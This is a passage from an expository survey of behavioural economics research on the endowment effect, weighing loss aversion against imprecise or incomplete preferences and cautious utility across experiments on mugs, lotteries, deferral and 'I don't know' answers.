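Zeiler (2018), in *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade*, a review of more than 150 studies, describes the economist John List's main experiments on whether people who trade for a living show the endowment effect. In 2003, List gave people at sports card shows one collectible and offered to swap it for another of equal value. Ordinary visitors tended to keep what they had received, but experienced dealers did not. The dealers said they meant to keep the collectibles, but they might have planned to resell them, which would make the collectibles more like tokens than mugs. List therefore repeated the test in 2004 with mugs and chocolate bars, and got the same result.

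Dealers may differ from visitors in ways other than experience, so in 2011 List assigned trading experience at random. Some people who reported no trades in a typical month received a lottery ticket for every sports card trade they made over the next six months, while others gained no experience. List then offered both groups swaps between mugs and pens.

| Time | Swapped, with trading experience | Swapped, without |
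|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 13% |
| After three months | 35% | 11% |
| After six months | 55% | 21% |

List acknowledged that people whom an experimenter had paid to trade may have thought the experimenter wanted them to trade mugs as well. Other evidence conflicts with the idea that experience simply removes the effect. Zeiler describes a study of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which a group that traded with tourists was reluctant to swap and an isolated group with little trading experience was not. The researchers could not assign people to these groups at random, so something else about the groups may explain the difference.

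If reluctance to trade is a mistake, experience should reduce it. Loss aversion is also consistent with List's results if experienced traders stop seeing a swap as a loss. The results are harder for Mandler to explain, because he saw no reason for the reluctance to fade if it serves people's interests. Experience cannot have filled in the missing preferences directly, because trading sports cards doesn't teach people whether they prefer a mug to a pen. But it could change what people do when they cannot rank two goods, since someone who has made dozens of harmless trades may become less wary of the next offer. A swap rate of 55% is also what we would expect if people chose almost at random.

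Advising someone else seems to have a similar effect. In a 1986 experiment that Zeiler describes, participants advised people who either owned a lottery ticket or could buy one for $2, and there was no gap between the two kinds of advice. Loss aversion explains this, since an adviser loses nothing. But if keeping the status quo is a way to avoid harm, a careful adviser should recommend it too. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with Mandler's account unless the advisers thought they knew what the ticket was worth.

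### Repeated markets

The gap often shrinks when people trade the same good several times. Kahneman and colleagues report no sign of learning, but in one of their experiments the ratio of the median selling price to the median buying price fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five mug markets. *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets* (Isoni, 2011) reviews later experiments that mostly used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid, or the person with the lowest asking price sells at the second-lowest asking price. Ratios that started at two or more often fell close to one after ten rounds.

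The gap between asking prices and bids may close over repeated second-price auctions because people learn to state their true values, or because they move towards the announced price. In a second-price selling auction, most sellers have asked for more than the announced price, so if everyone moves towards it, the average asking price falls. In a buying auction, most buyers have bid less than the price, so the average bid rises. The gap then closes even if nobody has learned anything about their own tastes. Knetsch and colleagues tested the two explanations with a ninth-price auction among ten traders, in which most sellers ask for less than the price and most buyers bid more. Asking prices rose over the rounds and bids fell, so the gap widened.

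This tendency to follow market prices is difficult to explain if people have precise values, because what a stranger pays for a mug does not change how useful the mug is. It makes more sense if their preferences are imprecise. Someone who is unsure about any price between $3 and $7 can move from $6 to $4 without contradicting their judgements. This explanation would be easier to test if researchers knew each person's range, since a market price of $1 should not persuade this person to sell for $1.

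Isoni instead proposes that people have one precise value for a good but dislike bad deals. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone who expects mugs to sell for $6. For each dollar below $6 that they sell it for, they feel as bad as if they had lost another $2. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a bargain gives them no extra pleasure. They would pay at most $3 for the mug. If they owned it, they would want at least $5, because at that price their $2 profit just offsets the annoyance of selling for $1 less than expected. If the market price moves to $3, the gap closes because the price they expect then equals the mug's value to them.

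In an earlier study that Isoni cites, participants explained their prices aloud. They mentioned the pain of giving something up in fewer than 3% of their explanations, and getting a good deal or avoiding a bad one in 17%. This counts against loss aversion as a conscious motive, though people may not know why they chose a price.

Lunn and Lunn (2014), in *What Can I Get For It*, also argue that people have prices in mind. They reanalysed data from seven experiments and compared buying and selling prices with the smallest sum that people would choose over the good. Relative to this sum, people who valued a good least asked for the most, and people who valued it most offered the least. Loss aversion with a fixed weight predicts the same proportions for everyone. The simplest form of imprecise preferences, in which everyone is unsure by the same number of dollars, predicts the first pattern but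 also predicts that people with high values would offer proportionally more.

### Expecting to keep the good

In 2006, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin revised the theory of loss aversion so that people measure losses against what they recently expected to have rather than what they own. The revision would explain why dealers part with their stock easily, since they never expected to keep it. It also predicts that experimenters can create or remove the endowment effect by changing expectations alone.

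The evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment by Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster, which Zeiler describes, each participant owned a mug or a pen and had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it. Those who expected to keep their good were less willing to swap. In a second experiment, people with an 80% chance of receiving a mug valued it 20% to 30% more than people with a 10% chance, a much smaller difference than the usual gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations.

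Heffetz and List then treated a mug and a pen identically except for the chance that each participant would end up owning it. They found no evidence that expectations alone could produce any of the endowment effect. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested another prediction of the revised theory, that owners become more willing to exchange their good voluntarily if they know the experimenter may force them to exchange it anyway. The results uniformly contradicted this prediction.

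These failures are consistent with any theory in which ownership itself matters, including status quo maintenance and the older version of loss aversion. Under Mandler's rule, owners' beliefs about how likely they were to lose a mug make no difference. Ericson and Fuster's first result would fit the rule only if people come to regard the outcome they expect as their status quo. The explanation that people misunderstand the task predicts no particular effect of expectations.

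### How similar the goods are

As with status quo bias, incomplete preferences predict a weaker effect for goods that are easy to compare. Several experiments in Zeiler's review fit this prediction. Gretchen Chapman found that people were not reluctant to exchange a good for an identical one, although this conflicts with Gal's finding that most students would keep their own quarter. Another team found no gap for mugs when participants knew they could buy as many as they liked just outside the door. In the same series of experiments, the gap for a chocolate bar vanished over repeated auctions, but the gap for a reduced risk of food poisoning persisted.

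If a nearby shop sells the same mug, its price gives the mug a precise value. Nobody needs to pay more than that price, and an owner who sells for more can replace the mug and keep the difference. Safety from illness has no such price, and people may have only a rough idea of what it is worth to them. Incomplete preferences therefore predict a larger gap between selling and buying prices for safety than for mugs. But loss aversion predicts much the same, because someone who can replace a mug at once has hardly lost it. Limited budgets may also contribute, since buyers can offer no more than they have, while owners can demand any sum for something irreplaceable.

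Experiments with goods that people hold only to exchange are more revealing. Tokens with a fixed cash value produce no gap, and the usual explanation is that loss aversion does not apply to things people intend to trade. In 1996, Eric van Dijk and Daan van Knippenberg found that a gap could appear for such goods when traders were unsure what price the goods would fetch, which they attributed to a wish to avoid regret. In 1998, they found evidence that a gap could also appear when traders could not easily compare the good they held with the one on offer. Both results also fit incomplete preferences, which could arise from imprecise beliefs about prices or from difficulty in comparing the goods. The results are harder to reconcile with loss aversion, unless uncertainty makes people see the exchange as a loss.

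### The size of the effect

John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, whom Isoni cites, reviewed 45 studies and found a median ratio of WTA to WTP of 2.6. The mean was 7.2 because a few studies reported very high ratios. If incomplete preferences caused all of a typical gap, someone who would pay at most $3 for a mug would be unable to rank it against any sum between $3 and about $7.80.

The true range may be narrower. Zeiler reports that two later meta-analyses, from 2005 and 2014, found significantly smaller gaps in studies that gave participants a real incentive to answer truthfully. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept* argues that the lack of such incentives may also have inflated the gap for public goods, such as wetlands. Some gaps are small even without special training. Dean reports an average buying price of $3.76 and an average selling price of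 $4.59, a ratio of about 1.2, for a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing.

The endowment effect can also reverse. In one experiment in Zeiler's review, people who had just watched a sad film clip named higher prices as buyers than as sellers. Neither loss aversion nor status quo maintenance can produce this reversal on its own, so mood must sometimes outweigh whatever normally makes people keep things.

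Zeiler concludes that no theory yet deserves to be called the leading one, and that reluctance to trade is too unstable to support general claims about how ownership affects value. Zeiler is a party to the dispute over training, and Ericson and Fuster still ranked loss aversion first in a 2014 review. But experiments on both sides clearly show the instability. This is a problem for any theory that attributes the whole effect to a fixed feature of people's preferences, whether an extra weight on losses or a range of prices they cannot rank.

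### Why a gap does not settle the question

Incomplete preferences and loss aversion both predict a gap between buying and selling prices. Either can also account for the size of the gap, because the experimenter has no separate measure of the range of prices at which people cannot rank the good against the money, or of the weight they put on losses.

Kahneman and colleagues came closest to separating loss aversion from incomplete preferences by adding a third group, called choosers, who owned nothing and picked either a mug or cash at each price. Like sellers, choosers left with either a mug or the money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Loss aversion predicts this pattern if people feel a loss when they give up a mug but not when they spend a few dollars. Incomplete preferences do not predict where choosers should settle between the buyers'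 price and the sellers', because choosers have no status quo to keep. If they had picked at random within that range, their median would have been about $5. The result therefore favours loss aversion, unless the choosers treated the cash as theirs and the mug as something they had to buy with it.

Asking more people to name prices in this way would not show whether they had a range in mind, because owners could choose only "I will sell" or "I will not sell" at each price. An owner who was certain that $5 was too little for the mug marked the same box as one who had no idea whether it was enough.

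## Loss aversion or imprecise preferences in buying and selling prices

Imprecise preferences and loss aversion can lead to the same buying and selling prices for a mug, but they make different predictions about how people will gamble and what people will choose when they own nothing.

### From a range of values to two prices

Suppose each utility function in a person's set puts one dollar value on the mug, and these values run from $3 to $7. Buying the mug for $4 would leave the person a dollar worse off on the least generous view. Buying is safe on every view only at $3 or less, and selling is safe on every view only at $7 or more. For someone who insists on this safety,

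WTP = the lowest value in the range, and WTA = the highest value in the range.

As with the free hours in the career example, no single view gives extra weight to losses. The gap arises because the views disagree and the person trades only when all of them favour it. Someone who traded whenever at least one view favoured it would show the reverse gap, and could lose $4 by buying the mug for $7 and then selling it for $3.

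*On the interpretation of the WTP/WTA gap as imprecise utility* (Giraud, 2010) uses the two prices to define preference. In this model, a person strictly prefers x to y exactly when their WTP for x exceeds their WTA for y, and any sum between the WTP and the WTA for a good can count as its value. A person whose range is $3 to $7 for the mug and $1 to $2 for a pen prefers the mug. If their range for a scarf is $5 to $9, they have no preference between the scarf and the mug. Giraud connects this imprecision to the limits of human perception, and suggests that someone who would buy a home for €299,000 would probably be just as willing to pay €300,000.

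Describing each good by a range alone loses some information. Suppose someone drops a dime into the mug. Under every utility function in the set, the mug with the dime is worth ten cents more than the plain mug, so the person prefers it. In Giraud's model, the person does not prefer it, because their WTP for the mug with the dime is $3.10 and their WTA for the plain mug is $7. The small-improvement test depends on people recognising such improvements, so a set of utility functions describes people better. Because the ranges omit this information, a researcher who knows only someone's buying and selling prices cannot tell which pairs of goods that person can rank.

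### One value and a weight on losses

Loss aversion produces a gap with a single utility function. Let G be the dollar value of the mug and λ the weight on losses, and suppose that the person values money dollar for dollar. A buyer gains the mug and loses the price, and so will pay until λ × WTP = G. A seller loses the mug and gains the price, and so asks for at least λ × G. Therefore

WTP = G/λ, and WTA = λG.

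If a person values a mug at $4.58 and weighs losses 1.53 times as much as gains, they will pay at most $3 to buy it and accept no less than $7 to sell it. These are the same prices as for a person with imprecise preferences who values the mug at somewhere between $3 and $7.

The weight λ should also affect how people gamble. Someone with a λ above 1 refuses an even chance of winning or losing $10, and the higher their λ, the larger the prize they need to risk a given loss. If the same weight causes the price gap, the people most reluctant to accept such gambles should have the largest gaps. A range of values does not imply this link, because a person can be unsure whether a mug is worth $3 or $7 and still be willing to bet $10 on a coin toss.

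Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, looked for this link in four surveys of 4,000 adults, selected by the polling company YouGov to represent the US population. Each participant gave buying and selling prices for two lottery tickets, such as one with an even chance of paying about $10 or nothing, and their choices affected their pay. The researchers used tickets because people might weigh a lost mug and a lost dollar differently, in which case finding no link would prove little. On average, participants asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68% when buying.

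Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways, and by each measure about half the participants were loss averse. Two of the measures were almost unrelated to the ratio of WTA to WTP (coefficients of −0.03 and −0.07). The coefficient for the third was −0.40, so people who appeared more loss averse tended to have smaller gaps between the two prices. Chapman and colleagues attribute this negative result to the wording of the question, which asked what sure amount was as good as a gamble and so resembled a request for a selling price. Careless answers are unlikely to have hidden a positive link, because the researchers took most measures twice, found that the answers agreed fairly well, and corrected for the remaining error.

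The researchers did find signs of a positive link among people with the highest scores on a short intelligence test and among students at the University of Pittsburgh. An earlier study of undergraduates at Brown University had also found one, as had a German study that used a physical object. A later survey of the general German population did not. The theory may have seemed to apply more widely than it does because students take part in so many experiments.

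Loss aversion can still matter for other behaviour. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured people's attitudes to gains and losses before studying how they worked and exchanged goods. These attitudes varied widely, and not everyone was loss averse. The effect of the experimental treatment varied with these attitudes in a way that fits the theory that people measure losses against what they expected to have. Earlier tests of that theory assumed everyone was loss averse, so they may have averaged together people who respond in opposite ways.

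### A difficulty for both explanations

Chapman and colleagues also found that people's buying prices revealed almost nothing about their selling prices. The correlation between the two was −0.11 after correction for error. This is awkward for loss aversion, but it also restricts what the ranges can look like. If m is the middle of a person's range and w is half its width, then WTA is m + w and WTP is m − w, so across people

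covariance of WTA and WTP = variance of m − variance of w.

If everyone's range were equally wide, people who asked for more would also offer more, and the correlation would be perfect. For the correlation to be near zero, people must differ about as much in the half-width of their ranges as in the midpoint. That is plausible for a lottery ticket, because its expected value is easy to work out, so people's midpoints may be close together. But the theory did not predict a correlation near zero, and we would expect a positive one for goods on which tastes differ more, such as mugs or paintings.

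In addition, 30% of participants had a reversed gap, meaning that they offered more to buy a ticket than they asked to sell it. The price lists were coarse, so the true share could be as low as 15%. These answers were not just slips, because 65% of the people with a reversed gap for one ticket also had one for the other. Status quo maintenance cannot produce a reversed gap. A loss aversion coefficient (λ) below 1, which means that losses weigh less than gains, can produce one, but then loss aversion should have been related to the gap.

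### Removing ownership from the prices

Loss aversion and imprecise preferences could both contribute to the gap between buying and selling prices. Lewandowski, Woźny and Jakubczyk (2025) point out in *Loss aversion or preference imprecision?* that existing models attribute the whole gap to one cause, and they offer a way to divide it between the two.

To remove the effect of ownership, they first replace selling with short-selling, in which a person who doesn't own a ticket issues one and promises to pay whatever it wins. Suppose a ticket costs 4 and pays either 10 or nothing. The buyer gains 6 or loses 4, while the issuer loses 6 or gains 4. Neither owns a ticket at the start, so if someone's price for issuing the ticket is higher than their price for buying it, ownership cannot be the reason.

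Next, they allow people to be unsure, which gives four boundary prices in place of the usual two:

- The buying price is the highest price at which the person prefers to buy.
- The no-buying price is the lowest price at which they are sure that not buying is at least as good.
- The no-short-selling price is the highest price at which they are sure that not issuing is at least as good.
- The short-selling price is the lowest price at which they prefer to issue.

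A person with complete preferences has no unsure range, so their buying price equals their no-buying price, and their short-selling price equals their no-short-selling price. A difference within either pair shows that their preferences are incomplete. *Incomplete preferences, willingness to pay, and willingness to accept* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2021) also shows how to use such prices to test for incompleteness.

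Lewandowski and colleagues give the example of someone whose four prices for the ticket are 2.39, 4.05, 5.95 and 7.61.

| Price of the ticket | Buying it | Issuing it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.39 | Would buy | Sure not to |
| 2.39 to 4.05 | Unsure | Sure not to |
| 4.05 to 5.95 | Sure not to | Sure not to |
| 5.95 to 7.61 | Sure not to | Unsure |
| Above 7.61 | Sure not to | Would issue |

The gap between the short-selling and buying prices is 7.61 − 2.39 = 5.22. Between 4.05 and 5.95, the person is sure that they want neither side of the bet, so imprecision cannot explain this 1.90 of the gap. In the bands on either side, each 1.66 wide, the person is unsure about one of the trades. These bands make up the other 3.32.

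This division may attribute too much of the gap to imprecision. At a price of 3, the person is unsure about buying the ticket but sure that they would not issue it. Counting imprecision only where the person is unsure about buying attributes 1.66 of the gap to imprecision and 3.56 to sure aversion. Counting it only where they are unsure about issuing gives the same figures, because the ticket's two outcomes are symmetric. Imprecision therefore accounts for between 32% and 64% of this person's gap.

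Which figure is right depends on what the person is unsure about, which cannot be inferred from the four prices alone. They fit someone who weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and thinks the chance of winning is either 40% or 60%. The two prices would be 2.39 and 5.95 at 40%, and 4.05 and 7.61 at 60%. The gap is 3.56 either way, so only the remaining 1.66 comes from imprecise beliefs. The same four prices also fit someone who knows that the odds are even but has two views of how much gains and losses matter. One view gives prices of 4.05 and 5.95, and the other gives 2.39 and 7.61. The two ranges overlap only in the 1.90 between 4.05 and 5.95, so imprecise tastes account for the remaining 3.32.

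The sure part of the gap also comes partly from ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra dollar is worth slightly less than the one before. Like loss aversion, it makes people demand more to issue a ticket than they would pay for it, though the effect is small for small sums. The method also has a practical limitation, because short-selling suits gambles better than goods. Asking people in an experiment to promise to deliver a mug they don't own would be possible but odd, so the method does not directly explain the original mug markets.

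### An experiment with an unsure answer

Lewandowski and colleagues tried the method on 92 students at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics. Each student considered gambles on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 90. The gambles paid 600 or 100, or in some cases 400 or 300. Some urns held equal numbers of the two colours, some had an unknown mix, and in others the colours of only 60 balls were known. For each price on a list, students answered "I certainly would buy", "I am not sure" or "I certainly would not buy". They also completed a similar list about issuing a ticket for the gamble. The researchers adapted these lists from a procedure that Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer proposed in 2015 to measure how imprecise people's preferences are.

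After removing incomplete answers, the researchers had 170 observations, each covering one student and one gamble. For the gambles that paid 600 or 100, they found four groups of people:

- those whose gap came entirely from sure answers;
- those whose gap came partly from sure aversion and partly from imprecision;
- those whose gap came entirely from imprecision;
- those whose sure component was negative, which means they liked to gamble, although imprecision still gave some of them a positive gap overall.

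If this variety is real, the gap between buying and selling prices has no single explanation, because loss aversion accounts for it in some people and imprecision in others. An experiment that reports only average prices could not detect these differences.

The evidence is preliminary, however. The researchers did not pay the students, and nothing depended on their answers. "I am not sure" may therefore describe someone who cannot rank the options, someone who has not bothered to think, or someone who has a slight preference and finds "certainly" too strong a word. Lewandowski and colleagues explain that payment would be difficult to arrange, because an unsure answer does not correspond to any action an experimenter could carry out and because a person who issues a ticket has to face a real loss. Other researchers have developed paid tests of incompleteness that avoid the first problem by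 letting participants hand over the decision.

The students' buying and short-selling prices were uncorrelated, as in the American surveys. Lewandowski and colleagues also report that students with larger gaps had more sure aversion, and they contrast this with the surveys, which found no link between the gap and loss aversion. The contrast is weaker than it looks because sure aversion is one component of the gap, so the two would be positively correlated even if imprecision varied at random. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion with separate questions, which is a stricter test.

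### Two cutoffs for people who own nothing

The mug study in *Choices without preferences* removes ownership more simply. It builds on earlier research into vague words, in which Italian participants gave either the minimum height of a tall man or the maximum height of a man who is not tall. The answers averaged 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm respectively. People apparently preferred not to call men between those heights either "tall" or "not tall".

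Sher and colleagues used similar wording to ask 470 business students about a university mug, and analysed 464 answers. Some students imagined owning the mug and gave the amount above which they would sell it, and others gave the amount below which they would buy it. The rest imagined choosing between the mug and a sum of money. Half gave the amount above which they would take the money, and half gave the amount below which they would take the mug.

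| Sentence the student completed | Students | Average amount |
|---|---|---|
| Above this amount, I would sell the mug | 115 | $11.23 |
| Below this amount, I would buy the mug | 118 | $7.02 |
| Above this amount, I would take the money | 116 | $9.50 |
| Below this amount, I would take the mug | 115 | $7.36 |

The first two rows show the usual endowment effect. The last two show a gap of $2.14 between groups of students who owned nothing and had the same options. A person with complete preferences has a single cutoff, because they stop taking the mug at the same amount at which they start taking the money. Loss aversion cannot explain the gap unless the wording made students think of one option as already theirs. Caution can explain it, because someone who is unsure about every sum between $7 and $10 will not say that they would take the money at $8, or that they would take the mug.

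The result also helps explain why the choosers in the original mug markets, who could not give a range, named a price so close to the buyers'. In the newer study, students who gave a cutoff for taking the mug also named an amount close to the buyers', but those who gave a cutoff for taking the money named a noticeably higher amount.

Ownership may still matter, since the gap was $4.21 for trades, about twice as large as for choices. The difference between these two gaps was not significant by the usual standard (p = .079), but this does not show that they are equal. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −$0.20 to $4.40. Trading might therefore add nothing to the gap or account for most of it, and loss aversion could explain whatever it adds.

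The students only imagined the mug and the money. The instructions also said that a very large sum would probably decide the choice one way and a very small sum the other, which may have encouraged students to treat the amounts in between as doubtful. A student with one precise value might also have started from a high figure when asked about amounts "above" the cutoff and not adjusted it down far enough. Finally, a student might hesitate to say they would take any sum above $8, yet readily take $8 if actually offered it.

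### Caution with complete preferences

The strongest rival to incomplete preferences shares most of the theory. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, also start with a person who has several utility functions and is unsure which to use. Their model, called cautious utility, then values every option by its worst case:

V(option) = the lowest sum of money that any utility function in the set treats as equally good.

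Options are changes from what the person has now. In their example, a mug may be worth $1 or $2. Buying it for p dollars is then worth 1 − p or 2 − p. V uses the lower value, 1 − p, so the person pays at most $1. Selling it for r dollars is worth r − 1 or r − 2, and the lower value is r − 2, so the person asks for at least $2. Incomplete preferences with status quo maintenance would produce the same prices, but V gives every option a number and so ranks every pair. A gap between buying and selling prices therefore cannot prove that preferences are incomplete, even if it clearly comes from uncertainty about value.

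Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite several findings in support of their model, cautious utility. The gap between buying and selling prices tends to be larger for unfamiliar goods, and it shrinks when people learn that the market price is between typical buying and selling prices. The gap also seems unrelated to loss aversion in gambles, and cautious utility allows people to have either one without the other. These findings are evidence that people have a range of values in mind, but they do not favour cautious utility over incomplete preferences, which explain the effects of familiarity and information equally well and do not require a link with loss aversion either.

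Using the worst case is only one way to complete a ranking. Qiu (2016), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, describes a person who averages over their utility functions but gives more weight to bad results than to good ones. If a good is worth either 0 or 1, with equal weight on each, Qiu's example gives a buying price of about 0.4 and a selling price of about 0.6, whereas using the worst case would give 0 and 1. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues mention a 1994 experiment that provides some evidence for prices inside the range, since people tended to choose selling prices above the middle of their range and buying prices below it. If people set prices as Qiu suggests, the gap between their buying and selling prices understates how unsure they are, because in the example it covers only about a fifth of the range.

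Cautious utility also makes predictions about gambles that incomplete preferences do not. A sure sum of money has the same value on every view, so caution lowers the value of gambles but not of sure sums. This explains the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour sure outcomes more than expected utility theory allows. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot accommodate people who take risks for a small chance of a large gain and avoid them when there is a small chance of a large loss. Such behaviour is evidence against the way the model completes the ranking, but not against the idea that people have a range of values.

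### Data that could separate the theories

Buying and selling prices do not distinguish the three explanations, but other tasks could. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a person who would pay at most $3 for a mug and sell it for no less than $7.

| Task | Loss aversion (value $4.58, weight 1.53) | Cautious utility (range $3 to $7) | Incomplete preferences (range $3 to $7) |
|---|---|---|---|
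| Choose the mug or cash, owning neither | Takes cash above $4.58 | Takes cash above $3 | No preference from $3 to $7 |
| Own the mug, and either sell it for $5 or pay $1 to keep it | Pays the $1 | Pays the $1 | No preference |

Cautious utility predicts that people choosing between the mug and cash will behave like buyers. This fits the original mug markets without the extra assumption about spending money that loss aversion needs. But cautious utility also predicts that choosers have a single cutoff, so the two cutoffs in the newer mug study, $9.50 and $7.36, are evidence against it and for incomplete preferences. A paid version of that study, with real mugs, would therefore be worth running.

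Reports of being unsure are weaker evidence against cautious utility than they seem. Lewandowski and colleagues show that if the person in their example completed the ranking cautiously, the unsure bands would disappear. The buying and no-buying prices would both be 2.39, and the other two would both be 7.61. Answering "I am not sure" at a price of 3 would then seem to contradict cautious utility. But the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also includes a smaller, usually incomplete ranking, containing only the comparisons the person is confident about. A defender could say that an unsure answer describes this smaller ranking, and that the person still has a definite preference when they have to act.

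The task with the $1 fee tests that defence because it removes the option of keeping the mug for free. Selling the mug for $5 is a gain of $2 on the least generous view of its value and a loss of $2 on the most generous. Someone who follows cautious utility considers only the loss, so they will reliably pay $1 to avoid it. Someone with incomplete preferences finds selling better on one view and paying better on the other. Status quo maintenance cannot help them choose, because neither option leaves things as they were. Their choices should therefore be less predictable, and they should often be willing to let someone else decide. The experimenter would have to measure each person's range of valuations first, because with a fee above $2 both theories predict that the person in this example would sell.

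## Experiments that let people say they cannot rank

Economists usually give participants what they choose so that their answers have real consequences, but someone who answers "I cannot rank these" has not chosen anything to receive. If that answer has no consequence, people lose nothing by giving it carelessly. Researchers have therefore attached other consequences to it, such as a delay, a decision by someone else or a coin toss. People may like or dislike these consequences in themselves, so any such method can lead researchers to mistake complete preferences for incomplete ones, or the reverse.

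Nielsen and Rigotti describe two early approaches. In experiments published in 1985 and 1987, Cohen, Jaffray and Said asked people to compare gambles with sure sums of money and let them answer "I do not know", in which case the experimenter chose for them. About 10% of participants showed indecision. Cubitt and colleagues later let people mark every sum about which they were unsure, and 87% of participants marked some. But as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), the range people marked did not affect their reward, which depended only on a single switching point that everyone also had to name. This may explain part of the difference between 10% and 87%, because people in the earlier experiments gave up control of the choice when they admitted doubt.

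### Paying to put off a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), whose design Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, made delay the consequence of not choosing. Participants could commit to a gamble or a sum of cash, each with a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose between them a week later. Someone who already knows they prefer the gamble should take it with the bonus. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted the gamble and the cash as incomparable for anyone who preferred waiting to either option with its bonus. This resembles the small-improvement test, but a person with complete preferences might also wait if they expected their tastes or their need for cash to change during the week.

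Costa-Gomes and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary goods. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, students saw every possible menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. Some students had to choose from every menu, and others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each student, who then made a final choice from it. One student in four won the headset they chose. In the later experiment, winners who had deferred on that menu lost 50p of their £8 allowance, and winners who changed an earlier choice lost £6.

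About 35% of the students who could defer did so at least once, and those students deferred on nearly half of the menus. The students who could defer also chose more consistently, with 71% never contradicting an earlier choice, compared with 57% of the students who had to choose every time.

This comparison favours the students who could defer, because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated people who chose at random from the same menus. Almost none of the simulated people were consistent when they had to choose from all 26 menus, but about 10% were consistent when they skipped the menus that real students had deferred on. Subtracting these shares from the students' results leaves 61% for those who could defer and 57% for the others, so most of the gap disappears. Another experiment, with lotteries,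 found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who could defer and people who could not.

A personality questionnaire gives better evidence. The researchers used it to compare the third of students who described themselves as most decisive with the third who described themselves as most indecisive.

| | Consistent when they had to choose | Consistent when they could defer |
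|---|---|---|
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Being able to defer made a large difference to indecisive students but almost none to decisive ones. We would expect this if indecisive students have more gaps in their preferences and fill them arbitrarily when they must choose. The indecisive students probably also deferred more, so they need a larger correction than the average of 10 points, but it would have to be three times that average to remove their advantage.

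Deferral itself is harder to interpret. Students paid the 50p only if they won a headset and the computer had drawn a menu on which they had deferred, so each deferral cost them about half a penny on average. The average cost was also below a penny in the earlier experiment, where some menus contained a single headset. Students could gain nothing by deferring on these menus, because they would have to take the same headset later, yet 58 did so, nearly 40% of those who could defer and had passed the comprehension quiz. The researchers left them out of the main analysis and report that including them would not weaken the results. But difficulty comparing headsets cannot explain deferral on a menu of one, and some deferrals on larger menus may have been equally casual.

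Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object to all designs of this kind because any delay has other possible explanations, including unstable tastes, a liking for flexibility and a wish to learn more. The £6 penalty makes flexibility a serious possibility, since a student with a slight preference could defer in case they changed their mind.

### Letting an algorithm choose

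Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to state only the preferences they actually had. Their online participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble, for example, paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm estimated each person's attitude to risk from the rankings and ties, ignoring every "I don't know". It then chose for them between two gambles they had not compared, and the chosen gamble could pay them a bonus. An arbitrary ranking could therefore distort the estimate used to choose their gamble.

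Of 639 people in the main experiment, 39% answered "I don't know" at least once, but they rarely did so more than a few times. This answer was given for about 3% of all comparisons, and for about 7% among the people who used it. Most of these people could therefore rank almost every pair, though the most undecided person answered "I don't know" for 17 of 50 comparisons.

These numbers also help to explain why Maltz and Romagnoli found no significant status quo bias when all the odds were known. If people cannot rank 3% of pairs, a typical person would have had fewer than one such pair among their 15.

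People tended to report gaps between gambles that paid very different amounts and ties between gambles that paid similar amounts, which supports the view that the two answers mean different things to them. The gaps came more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs. Among participants who were certain how likely a verb was, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When the researchers told new participants the exact odds, 37% reported a gap, so better information about the odds would have helped very few of the people who reported gaps.

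In another treatment, the share of people who reported at least one gap rose to 76%. The researchers describe the options as more complex, but they had also concealed some of the prizes. In one comparison, both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb, and otherwise each paid a different unknown amount between $0 and $20. 36% of people said they could not rank these gambles, and about half said so when the researchers put the unknown amounts into long formulas. The treatment shows that people are willing to say "I don't know" when they have good reason to, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they cannot rank complicated options whose details they know in full.

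The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the payment method. Participants knew too little about the algorithm to work out whether an honest answer was always best for them. Halevy and colleagues add that the algorithm could not learn that someone preferred a random mixture of two gambles to either one. Nielsen and Rigotti rely instead on checks of how people behaved. When the two gambles in a pair were identical, 93% of people called them a tie. A different algorithm, with different incentives, produced similar answers.

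### Whether reversals reveal hidden gaps

The same participants also compared the same gambles when they had to rank one above the other. These forced choices were less consistent. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0% of them, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences that participants stated when they could also report a tie or say they could not rank the gambles. Counting violations that involve ties raises the 1.7% to 3.3%.

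Nielsen and Rigotti attribute a significant part of the difference to ties and gaps, because 29% of the violations under forced choice involved a pair that the person had marked as a tie or a gap when allowed to. But such pairs also appeared in 22% of the comparisons that satisfied transitivity. Ties and gaps were therefore only slightly more common in the violations, most of which must have another source.

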